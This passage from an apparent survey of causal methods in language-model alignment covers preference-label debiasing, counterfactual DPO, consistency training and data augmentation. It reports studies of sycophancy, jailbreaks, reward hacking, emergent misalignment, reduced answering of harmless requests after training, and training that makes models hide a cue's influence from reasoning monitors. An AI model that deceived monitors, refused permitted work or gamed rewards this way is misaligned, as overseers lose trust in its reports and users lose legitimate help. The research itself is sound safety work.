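Xia and colleagues planted a different bias in the AI judge for each of three tasks. For film reviews it favoured the answer listed first, for summaries the longer one, and for dialogue the one that its own model found more probable. It agreed with the reliable labels only 63 to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the pairs had reliable labels, but no people were involved. A sentiment classifier supplied them for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks. Win rates according to the same source were:

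| | Film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the mixed labels | 83.1% | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| DB-DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.7% |
| DPO on reliable labels only, for all pairs | 89.9% | 81.6% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO closed between 28% and 55% of the gap to training on fully reliable labels. With a GPT model not used in training as the judge, it also beat ordinary DPO by about two points on summaries and dialogue. On summaries, most of the gain came from subtracting the bias, since DB-DPO already reached 74.0% with all weights set to 1.

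These comparisons omit an important baseline, DPO on only the reliable 20% of labels. When judge and rater disagree in more than a third of pairs, the measured difference between them is noisy. For a single average like the 56% above, the correction would usually be noisier than the human labels alone. Training a policy is a different problem, but the AI labels may have added little.

The strongest version of DIPO adds a term based on the reliable labels. It reached 75.8% on summaries, compared with 69.8% without the term. Xia and colleagues point out that the term also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from its starting point.

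### Learning from clicks and copies

Users reveal preferences without filling in a rating. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that signals such as mouse movement greatly improved reward models' predictions on 695 pairs of answers. Ordinary product logs are harder to interpret, because most satisfied users do nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copied answer as the result of two events. The user liked the answer, with probability $q(x)$, and was inclined to act on that, with probability $t(x)$, called the propensity:

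$$P(\text{copy}\mid x)=q(x)\,t(x)$$

Suppose users like 50% of factual answers and copy 60% of the ones they like, for a copy rate of 30%. They like 80% of conversational replies but copy only 5% of the ones they like, for a copy rate of 4%. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as disliked would score factual answers much higher. Dividing each copy rate by its propensity, the share of liked answers that users copy, recovers the like rates of 50% and 80%.

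The method, ImplicitRM, has to learn the propensities too. It trains one network for $q$ and another for $t$, and uses both to estimate the chance that the user liked an answer without copying it:

$$P(\text{liked}\mid\text{not copied})=\frac{q\,(1-t)}{1-q\,t}$$

For the conversational reply, this is $0.76/0.96$, or 79%, so training treats an uncopied reply as mostly positive. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these estimated chances are correct.

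That condition is hard to meet, because the copy rate alone gives only the product of $q$ and $t$. A 4% copy rate could mean that users like 80% of replies and copy 5% of those, or that they like 5% and copy 80% of those. The chance that a user liked an uncopied reply is 79% in the first case and 1% in the second. A developer needs outside information, such as a survey of a random sample of users, to tell which explanation is right.

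Wang and colleagues simulated the copying behaviour from datasets with known ratings, and made the propensity to act depend on the true preference. The share of variation in that preference that each reward model explained was:

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers count as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
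| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The standard corrections sometimes did worse than no correction, because they still treated uncopied answers as negative. Double robustness protects against a wrong model of the ratings or the weights, but not against misinterpreting the data. ImplicitRM also gave the safest policies after reinforcement learning, raising one model's score on the HarmBench safety test from 0.84 to 0.93. Real logs would be a harder test, since users also copy answers for reasons other than liking them.

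Wang, Pan and colleagues account for some of this noise in *CausalRM*. (A different method with the same name splits a representation into causal and non-causal factors.) They reweight each answer by the propensity to give feedback and correct for mistaken clicks or votes. They report gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks.

### When the weights explode

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance weight is also a product, and small differences at each token compound. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the answer's length, which makes plain importance sampling impractical.

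Suppose the reference policy chose between two options with equal probability at every token, and the new policy chooses between them 57% to 43%. The average squared weight is then 1.02 for one token, 49 for 200 tokens and about 16,000 for 500. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of logged answers by this figure gives how many equally weighted answers would be as informative. By that measure, 10,000 answers of 200 tokens are as informative as about 200 equally weighted answers, and 10,000 answers of 500 tokens are less informative than one.

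Researchers therefore limit the weights. In training, Xu and colleagues kept them between 0.04 and 2.5. Xia and colleagues kept them between 0.8 and 1.25 for DIPO, and found that slightly wider limits lowered the win rates. Limits reduce the noise but weaken the correction. In the two-answer example, limits of 0.8 and 1.25 would raise the weight of 0.4 to 0.8 and lower the weight of 1.6 to 1.25, and the estimate with the stuck preference model would be 0.52 instead of 0.56. A correction matters most when the two policies differ greatly, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that high variance may remain a problem in that case.

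Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use weights for a different purpose, namely to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. A reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly makes its best compromise on the answers in its training data. As the policy drifts away from those answers, that compromise becomes a poor one, even with unlimited data. They therefore pause training at intervals and refit the reward model on the same labels, giving each pair the weight

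$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Pairs that resemble the current policy's answers then count more. Because the formula multiplies the weights of two answers, the product can grow even faster, and the paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. One remedy is to raise every weight to a power below 1, which reduces variance but adds some bias. Ackermann and colleagues report better policies than PPO and DPO on summaries and chatbot answers, without new labels.

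### Recovering human bias exactly

All these estimators target the preferences in the trusted labels, including any bias that raters share. In the two-answer example, suppose $a$ is longer and would beat $b$ only 60% of the time if raters ignored length. The total preference without the length bias would then be 0.53, but the doubly robust estimate would still be 0.56.

The doubly robust correction can even restore a bias that a developer has removed from the preference model. Suppose a developer trains the model to ignore length, and it correctly estimates a 60% chance that $a$ would be preferred on its merits. The direct method then gives the desired 0.53. But the logged labels still favour $a$ 70% of the time, so the doubly robust estimator treats the ten-point difference as a model error and, with correct weights, returns to 0.56. A developer who combines DRPO with one of the debiased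 reward models described earlier would therefore need to remove the same bias from the labels. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model trained on preferences for harmful content may reproduce it.

Removing such a bias requires outside information. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, treat the labels as a mixture of the preference they want and some known biases. Their method needs an extra dataset for each bias, in which that bias is especially strong. The model first learns to show the bias whenever a special trigger appears in the prompt, and the main training then steers it away from that behaviour. With length bias planted in 30% of the labels, the method's answers averaged 363 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with the starting model's answers, while DPO's averaged 407 tokens and won 36%. A DPO variant for noisy labels won 57%, but its answers averaged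 450 tokens.

The framework of Xia and colleagues is another option, because its small trusted set does not have to come from ordinary raters. If experts checked the answers in that set for correctness, the same formulas would correct a large set of ordinary human labels towards the experts' judgement.

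## Changing the prompt or the model's output during alignment training

Developers can also change the policy's prompt or output during training, and train on the difference this makes. Prompts are easier to edit cleanly than answers, since a developer can add "I think the answer is B" to a question without changing any other words.

### The reward model as an instrument

An early method, causality-aware alignment, compares outputs. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning as Debiasing*, wanted to explain why a language model may continue a harmless sentence with an insult. (They are a different group from the Xia and colleagues who corrected AI labels with human ones.) In their example, a prompt that begins "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone" leads to "being ignorant", because expressions of certainty often appear near insults in the pretraining data. Their causal graph is

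$$U\rightarrow L,\qquad U\rightarrow X,\qquad X\rightarrow L,\qquad X\rightarrow Y\leftarrow L$$

where $U$ is the pretraining data, $X$ the prompt, $L$ the language model and $Y$ its output. Both $U$ and $X$ influence the model and also reach the output by another route, so they are confounders. The proposed remedy uses the reward model as an instrumental variable.

An instrumental variable helps to estimate the effect of a treatment that nobody can assign at random. It must influence the treatment, have no causes in common with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the treatment. For an instrument $Z$, a treatment $D$ and an outcome $Y$, the standard estimate is

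$$\hat\tau=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,D)}$$

Suppose a developer gives writers one of two templates at random. One template raises the share of answers with bullet points from 30% to 70%, and raters' approval from 50% to 54%. If the template affects approval only through bullet points, then bullet points raise approval by $0.04/0.40$, or 10 percentage points. This holds even if the best writers like bullet points, because the developer assigned the templates at random.

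Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests random templates as a remedy for reward hacking, but uses them to estimate the effect of quality rather than format. This use is harder to justify because a template that leaves the content alone doesn't change the content's quality, and raters may respond to the format directly.

A reward model meets some of the conditions, since it influences the language model through training and, during PPO, affects the output in no other way. But Xia and colleagues also require that it inherit no biases from the pretraining data or the prompt, and they acknowledge that their reward models may not meet this condition. A test by Fein and colleagues supports this doubt. They took questions on which reward models preferred the correct answer and added a user's wrong suggestion. The five models then preferred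 the suggestion in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces such errors to raters who favour agreement.

Even an unbiased reward model would not be an instrument in the usual sense, because an instrument has to vary and training uses one fixed reward model. The ratio above is therefore undefined, and Xia and colleagues don't calculate it. They also don't need an instrument, because a developer can set the language model's parameters directly and run the old and new versions on the same prompts.

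### An easy tweak to PPO?

The training procedure does compare the two versions:

1. The policy and the initial model each write an output for the same prompt.
2. The reward model scores both, giving $r$ and $r_{\text{init}}$.
3. The example gets the weight $w=|r_{\text{init}}-r|$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. PPO proceeds as usual, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.

The weight does not depend on the direction of the change. Scores of 0.2 and 0.9 give a weight of 0.7 before rescaling, regardless of which model has the higher score.

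Xia and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and web text without toxicity, and T5, another small model, to summarise news without biased language. Off-the-shelf classifiers served as reward models, and two classifiers that training had not used provided a further check. The scores, with the two held-out classifiers averaged, were:

| | Positive reviews (higher is better) | Toxicity (lower is better) | Bias, CNN/DailyMail (lower is better) | Bias, XSum (lower is better) |
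|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training classifier: untrained | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| PPO | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Causality-aware | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Held-out classifiers: untrained | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| PPO | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Causality-aware | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Supervised fine-tuning, the other baseline, did worse than PPO on all four tasks. The new method beat PPO on all four, but its lead on the summaries was much smaller when measured with the held-out classifiers, so part of that gain may be specific to the classifier used in training.

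In ACL ARR's *Meta Review of Paper1770 by Area Chair mboG* (2024), the area chair recommended the paper but described its method as essentially "an easy tweak to PPO". That describes the algorithm accurately, and the researchers agreed in their replies that it amounts to scaling each example's loss. The tweak does seem to help. When a reviewer asked whether PPO would catch up with more training, the researchers reported that toxicity after 1,100 steps was 0.110 for PPO and 0.074 for their method.

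The causal explanation for the gain is weaker. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the weight only measures how much the reward differs between two random outputs. It is largest on prompts where the model sometimes writes something toxic and sometimes doesn't, which are also the prompts where reinforcement learning can gain the most. The weight would be just as large if the prompt were an explicit request for an insult.

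The weighting also weakens the KL penalty on prompts where the reward hardly changes, because the penalty is part of the weighted loss. The method's advantage over PPO in toxicity was 0.034 with the penalty and 0.009 without it, although removing the penalty made both models' text much less fluent. Testing the method against PPO at several penalty strengths, and against a version with the same weights shuffled among examples, would show whether the comparison of outputs matters.

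### Preference pairs from instructions

Counterfactual DPO changes the prompt and needs no reward model. Butcher (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, has the model answer a question with and without an extra instruction, such as "be concise". Training then treats both answers as replies to the same prompt, and the developer's choice of instruction determines the winner. There are four versions:

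| Version | Winner written with | Loser written with | Prompt in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Wanted instruction | No instruction | Plain |
| Discouraging | No instruction | Unwanted instruction | Plain |
| Contrastive | Wanted instruction | Unwanted instruction | Plain |
| Instruction negation | No instruction | Unwanted instruction | Includes the unwanted instruction |

The first three make a style the default. Instruction negation teaches the model to ignore a request.

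The developer decides when the instruction appears, so no confounder can explain an average difference between the two sets of answers. But the instruction may change other attributes besides the one the developer wants, and DPO trains on all of these changes.

Butcher tested the method on a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples per task. The tasks were to summarise news without naming anyone, to avoid social bias on a benchmark called BBQ, and to add no information beyond a given text:

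| | Names per summary | BBQ score | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.37 | 61.7% | 92.4% |
| Untrained, wanted instruction in the prompt | 1.25 | 67.0% | 93.2% |
| Encouraging | 0.20 | 59.4% | 94.4% |
| Discouraging | not tested | 66.9% | 93.3% |
| Contrastive | 0.60 | 66.7% | 96.0% |

On bias, the best training only matched the effect of putting the instruction in the prompt. On the other two tasks it had a larger effect than the prompt, probably because DPO pushes the policy away from the rejected response as well as towards the preferred one. The gain in factual consistency may come partly from shorter answers, since the wanted instruction also asked for concision, and a model has fewer chances to invent something in a short answer.

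The encouraging version increased bias and lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 81.8% to 61.4%. Butcher suggests that the model had trouble following an abstract instruction to be unbiased. But the same instruction raised the untrained model's BBQ score by five points, so an unwanted side effect of the training pairs seems at least as likely. HellaSwag accuracy changed little in the other Counterfactual DPO runs, though it rose slightly for the discouraging version on the bias task.

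Instruction negation also worked. When prompted to include names, the model trained to leave them out included an average of 1.78 per summary before it was trained to ignore that instruction, and 0.32 afterward.

### Answering alike with and without a cue

Consistency training applies a similar contrast to irrelevant cues, such as a user's stated opinion. Tie training asks a reward model to be indifferent to style, while consistency training asks the policy to be indifferent to part of its prompt. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a plain question $x$. It then trains to give that answer $y$ to the question with a cue added, $\tilde x$:

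$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)$$

Nobody has to know the right answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method of their own, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT makes the model's internal activations on $\tilde x$ resemble those on $x$, at the tokens after the cue. They also tested DPO with the plain-question answer as winner and the cued answer as loser, which is the same construction as instruction negation. The share of questions on which each model resisted a user's wrong suggestion was:

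| | Untrained | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

DPO did best on the smallest model but made Gemini worse. A likely reason is that Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so many of its rejected answers were as good as the preferred ones. Yamamoto and Kawahara found the same problem in their factual training pairs.

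With BCT and ACT, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose or fell by at most 2.5 points. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when the training used old answers from GPT-3.5 instead of Gemini's own. The side effects were larger when Irpan and colleagues used BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, but on another test, the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

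BCT trains on answers that the model wrote beforehand to a different prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the policy answer the cued question and compare its token probabilities with those of a frozen copy that reads the plain one. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

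This is the KL penalty from RLHF, except that the reference policy doesn't see the cue. Across three models, the average rate of giving the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with the new method. Some of those answers would have been wrong even without the cue. The cue's effect, measured as the rate with the cue minus the rate without it, fell by 36% to 72% with BCT and by 76% to 85% with the new method. BCT also lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of ability, while the new method lowered scores by about 7 points at most.

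### Matching outcomes instead of answers

Training a model to match whole answers to questions without a cue, such as a user's opinion, can teach it to hide the cue's influence. The answer to the question without the opinion never mentions it, so training discourages the model from mentioning the opinion even when it still affects the model's answer. Developers who read the model's reasoning to check for such influence would then miss it.

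Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, therefore train only on the outcome. Their method, RMCT, samples 128 answers to each version of a question and counts how often the model picks the suggested option. Let $p$ be that rate with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it, and let $T$ be 1 if a given answer picks the option and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer to the cued question earns the reward

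$$-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

If the model picks the option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, an answer that picks the option gets a reward of $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and any other answer gets $0.14$. Once the rates match, every reward is zero. The reward never depends directly on the content of the reasoning.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to resist one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on it and five other cues. BCT worked better than RMCT on the trained cue. On the new cues, the methods worked equally well for Llama, but only RMCT helped gpt-oss-20b. BCT made both models much less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer. RMCT mostly avoided this, though it made gpt-oss-20b mention the trained cue less often. Neither method significantly changed accuracy without a cue. RMCT needed only 64 questions, compared with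 2,048 for BCT, but sampled 16,384 answers to them.

The methods in this section make different comparisons:

| | What changes | What stays fixed | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-aware alignment | The model that writes the output | Prompt and reward model | Reward, weighted by the size of its change |
| Counterfactual DPO | An instruction | Question and the model that writes both answers | Preference for one of the two answers |
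| BCT, ACT and on-policy training | A cue | Question and reference policy | The reference policy's answer, activations or token probabilities without the cue |
| RMCT | A cue | Question | The gap between two rates of choosing an option |

Only the consistency methods directly train the model to try to reduce an intervention's effect to zero. They use the model's behaviour without the cue as the target, so they can preserve its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in models deliberately trained to misbehave, consistency training suppressed reward hacking but amplified sycophancy. In their jailbreak tests, Irpan and colleagues avoided preserving faults by keeping only prompts on which the model behaved well without the added text.

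### When the cue is right

A user's opinion can also be evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a 50% chance of being correct, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. The user suggests B, and users like this one name the correct option 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The chance that B is correct is then

$$\frac{0.3\times0.7}{0.3\times0.7+0.5\times0.1+0.2\times0.1}=0.75$$

A perfectly consistent model would still answer A, which now has an 18% chance of being correct.

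Most tests of consistency training use only wrong suggestions, so they can't show whether the training also makes models less likely to follow correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with BCT, ACT, RMCT and a method that matches attention patterns. They took questions that the models got wrong and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. All four methods made the models follow both kinds of suggestion less often, by about the same amount. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

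The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question. On prompts where the original Llama model followed cues at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the harmful influence of cues placed before the answer options, but only 17% for cues placed after them. RMCT depended least on position in Llama. In Gemma, some of RMCT's apparent success came from the trained model's habit of answering D, which it did on 54% of questions without a cue. This habit makes a model follow suggestions of other letters less often, even if it hasn't learned to ignore cues.

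BCT's effect comes only partly from the contrast between prompts. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on its own answers to plain questions, without any cues, this reduced cue following two thirds as much as BCT did for the type of cue used in BCT's training. The same control increased cue following in Llama.

Using the correct answers to adjust BCT's targets didn't make it selective. It mostly weakened BCT's effect on both right and wrong suggestions. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right. The trained models kept their performance when the suggestion was right. This approach needs questions with known answers, which consistency training was meant to do without.

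## Causal methods in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning usually happens before preference data is collected, but it can teach spurious features too. The loss falls when the model reproduces any part of a demonstration, including the accidental parts.

The open model Tulu 3 learned a stock phrase from mathematics examples and also used it in some coding answers. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched 10,000 of its training examples for features of prompts that tend to occur with particular features of answers. Answers to mathematics prompts often contained "I hope it is correct", which was part of the format requested from the model that wrote the demonstrations. Tulu 3 used the phrase in coding answers mainly when the question had several parts and featured a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model,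 never used it.

Sentence structure can mislead a model similarly. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models associate a subject area with the grammatical patterns common in its training examples, and that this association sometimes overrides the meaning of a prompt. They detected the problem in OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o.

### Changing the label and keeping the rest

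Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited examples so that a spurious feature stops predicting the label. Consider a model that classifies restaurant reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| "We sat on the terrace, and the food was delicious." | Positive |
| "We sat on the terrace, and the food was tasteless." | Negative |

An editor can write a counterpart to each training example by changing the part of the text that determines the label, updating the label to match and keeping the rest. Suppose a dataset has 100 reviews that mention a terrace, 80 positive and 20 negative. Adding a counterpart for each gives 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with a terrace, so the word no longer predicts the label. "Delicious" still predicts it, because the editor replaces that word when turning a positive review negative.

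*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applied this to natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the hypotheses in SNLI, a standard dataset, still scored 69%, although the label depends on both sentences. After retraining with edited examples, it scored 44%. Models that saw both sentences had these accuracies:

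| Training data | Ordinary test | Edited test |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary examples | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 examples, four fifths of them edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 ordinary examples | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on edited examples raised accuracy on the edited test more than training on 60 times as much ordinary data, but it lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by about four points. However, the edited test was made with the same kind of editing as the training examples, which gives models trained on edits an advantage.

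Human editing is expensive, so Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, automated it. They split each premise into phrases and had GPT-3 replace one phrase at a time to produce a chosen new label. A separate model, the teacher, then kept an edit only if it raised the probability of that label enough:

$$\Delta = p(l'\mid P',H)-p(l'\mid P,H)$$

Here $P$ and $P'$ are the premise before and after the edit, $H$ is the unchanged hypothesis and $l'$ is the new label. Human annotators found that 83% of a sample of the edits had the intended label, about the same as for human edits.

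Chen and colleagues added the new data to 100,000 SNLI examples and trained RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters). They report that average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.5% on seven robustness tests and from 76.7% to 79.4% on three tests with different kinds of data. A plain average of the seven robustness scores gives a smaller gain, from 74.8% to 79.9%. Some of the improvement may come from the larger training set or from information already in GPT-3 and the teacher model, rather than from the counterfactual pairing.

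Incomplete edits can teach a model to ignore useful information. Suppose the first review also praised a kind waiter, and the editor changed only the words about the food. The kind waiter would then appear equally often with both labels, just like the terrace, and the model would learn to ignore the service. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this problem and notes that it can easily arise when editors rely on simple patterns. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the result myopia and reports that two extra training constraints improved accuracy on new kinds of data by 1.0% to 5.9%.

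### Changing the writer and keeping the label

Another form of augmentation keeps the label and changes the spurious feature. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the clinical notes mentioned at the start. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to diagnose from a caregiver's writing style, which fails in a hospital with different staff.

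The remedy is to estimate the note that each caregiver would have written about each patient, and to train on all of these notes with the original diagnosis. Feder and colleagues represent notes as vectors and borrow a method from economics called difference-in-differences. To estimate caregiver $c$'s discharge summary for patient $i$, they find a similar patient $j$ whose summary $c$ did write, and compute

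$$\hat x_i(c)=x_i^{\text{pre}}+\big(x_j-x_j^{\text{pre}}\big)$$

where $x^{\text{pre}}$ is an earlier note from the same hospital stay. The patients have similar medication and laboratory results, and the same caregiver wrote both earlier notes. The method assumes that $c$ would have changed both patients' notes in the same way.

It also assumes that the matching data include everything that affects both the choice of caregiver and the text. Feder and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that imitated this caregiver's notes without seeing the patient's measurements might treat a blood pressure reading as part of the style and invent one.

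On notes from other hospitals, the method raised precision (the share of reported conditions that are correct) by more than seven percentage points and recall (the share of actual conditions found) by more than eight. A related method for restaurant reviews uses a language model to rewrite each review in the style of matched examples. When the researchers planted a correlation between ratings and mentions of food, the method raised accuracy from 64% to 75%. Reweighting the original examples gave 68%, and using a language model to generate more examples without matching gave 62%, so generated text alone did not explain the gain.

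### Requiring the same rule in every environment

Augmented data can also serve as an environment, meaning a version of the data in which the spurious correlation differs. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Suppose "he" goes with positive labels in 60% of sentences that contain "he" or "she". Swapping the pronouns while keeping the labels creates an environment in which "she" goes with positive labels in 60% of them. Any weight on the pronoun that helps in one environment hurts in the other, so only a weight of zero is best in both.

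Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) found that a language model with its gender associations removed could regain them when fine-tuned on an ordinary task such as classifying film reviews. To prevent this, their method, *Causal-Debias*, swaps words like "he" and "she" to create counterfactual sentences, adds similar sentences from other texts to cover more ways of writing about each group, and trains on the originals and counterfactuals with an invariance objective. They report far fewer stereotyped associations in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, with little loss of performance on three language tasks.

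The developer has to decide which words are irrelevant to the task. Pronouns shouldn't affect the sentiment of a review, but they are needed to work out whom a sentence refers to. Wu and colleagues also point out that the method relies on fixed word lists, which makes it hard to extend to subtler biases or to people who belong to several groups.

### Keeping pretrained knowledge

Fine-tuning can also lose useful knowledge. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Commonsense Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models via Causal Inference*, explain this loss with the graph

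$$P\rightarrow H_0\leftarrow X\rightarrow H\rightarrow \hat Y$$

where $P$ is the pretraining data, $X$ the fine-tuning data, $H_0$ and $H$ the representations before and after fine-tuning, and $\hat Y$ the prediction. Two arrows meet at $H_0$, which makes it a collider and blocks any effect of $P$ on $\hat Y$. Holding a collider fixed links its causes. If a school admits only pupils with high grades or musical talent, for example, the two become negatively correlated among its pupils. Zheng and colleagues therefore try to restore the influence of pretraining by holding $H_0$ fixed.

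In practice, their method, Causal Effect Tuning, groups questions that have the same answer. "What has metal wings?" and "What is a fast but expensive way to send small cargo?" both have the answer "airplane". For a question $x_0$ with correct answer $a$ and $k$ such neighbours, up to five, training maximises

$$W_0\,p(a\mid x_0)+\frac{1-W_0}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p(a\mid x_j)$$

If $W_0=0.9$ and there are five neighbours, each neighbour gets a weight of 0.02. Questions without neighbours get ordinary fine-tuning.

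RoBERTa-large improved from 54.0% to 57.6% on QASC, a set of science questions, and from 68.1% to 70.8% on OpenBookQA. With 5% of the CommonsenseQA training data, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 56.2%. The choice of neighbours matters, since random ones gave smaller gains, reaching 55.8% on QASC and 68.5% on OpenBookQA.

The causal explanation is less convincing. The graph leaves out the main way pretraining affects a fine-tuned model, which is by supplying its initial parameters. Zheng and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the influence of those parameters fades during training, but acknowledge that real models don't forget everything. When they trained repeatedly on three tasks in turn, ordinary fine-tuning lost only 0.3 points on CommonsenseQA by the third round and improved on the other two tasks. The method may help mostly because it shows the model several questions for each answer.

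### From small classifiers to chat models

The problem these methods address clearly exists in chat models, but most of the remedies have only been shown to work on small classifiers. A classifier has a few possible labels, so an editor can change one to another. A demonstration for a chat model is a whole answer, and a question like "How should I prepare for an interview?" has no single opposite answer. The closest equivalent is rewriting answers for reward models. Writing good counterfactuals is easier now than when Chen and colleagues used GPT-3 for it, but a developer still has to decide what should change.

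Spurious features are sometimes harder to find than to remove. Once somebody notices "I hope it is correct" in Tulu 3's training data, deleting it is easy. A spurious correlation can also sometimes be left in the data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews in which mentions of ambiance went with higher ratings, then tested it on reviews with the reverse pattern. When the model was told during training to rate reviews that mention ambiance more highly, and then tested without that instruction, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation.

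### Removing a concept while the model trains

A more recent approach intervenes inside the model instead of changing the examples or prompts. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on the same code presented as educational material didn't have this effect.

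In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) interpret the result with a causal graph. In this graph, the way developers assemble the data is a confounder because it determines both the task (writing insecure code) and the persona of the writer, who hides the flaws on purpose. A model trained on the data therefore learns the persona along with the task.

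Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent a model from learning an unwanted persona during fine-tuning. A language model represents each token as a vector of activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. CAFT finds candidate directions with principal component analysis, which picks out the main directions of variation, or with a sparse autoencoder. Someone then has to identify which candidates represent the unwanted concept. A simple alternative for finding the direction is to subtract the average activations for normal answers from those for misaligned answers.

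During fine-tuning, CAFT removes the part of each activation vector $h$ that lies along such a direction $d$, a vector of length one:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

Removing the component of $h=(3,4)$ along the concept direction $d=(1,0)$ leaves $(0,4)$. A change that works only through the removed concept can't reduce the training loss, so the model has to learn the task in another way.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that this also removes whatever the original model legitimately used the concept for. Their method, GRASP, blocks only new reliance on it and needs no labels:

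1. Fine-tune the model normally, using an added weight matrix $\Delta W$ in each of many places in the network.
2. Find the strongest pattern in each matrix, given by its leading singular vectors $u$ and $v$.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and train again from the original model, removing that pattern from every gradient $g$: $\;g\leftarrow g-\langle g,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$.

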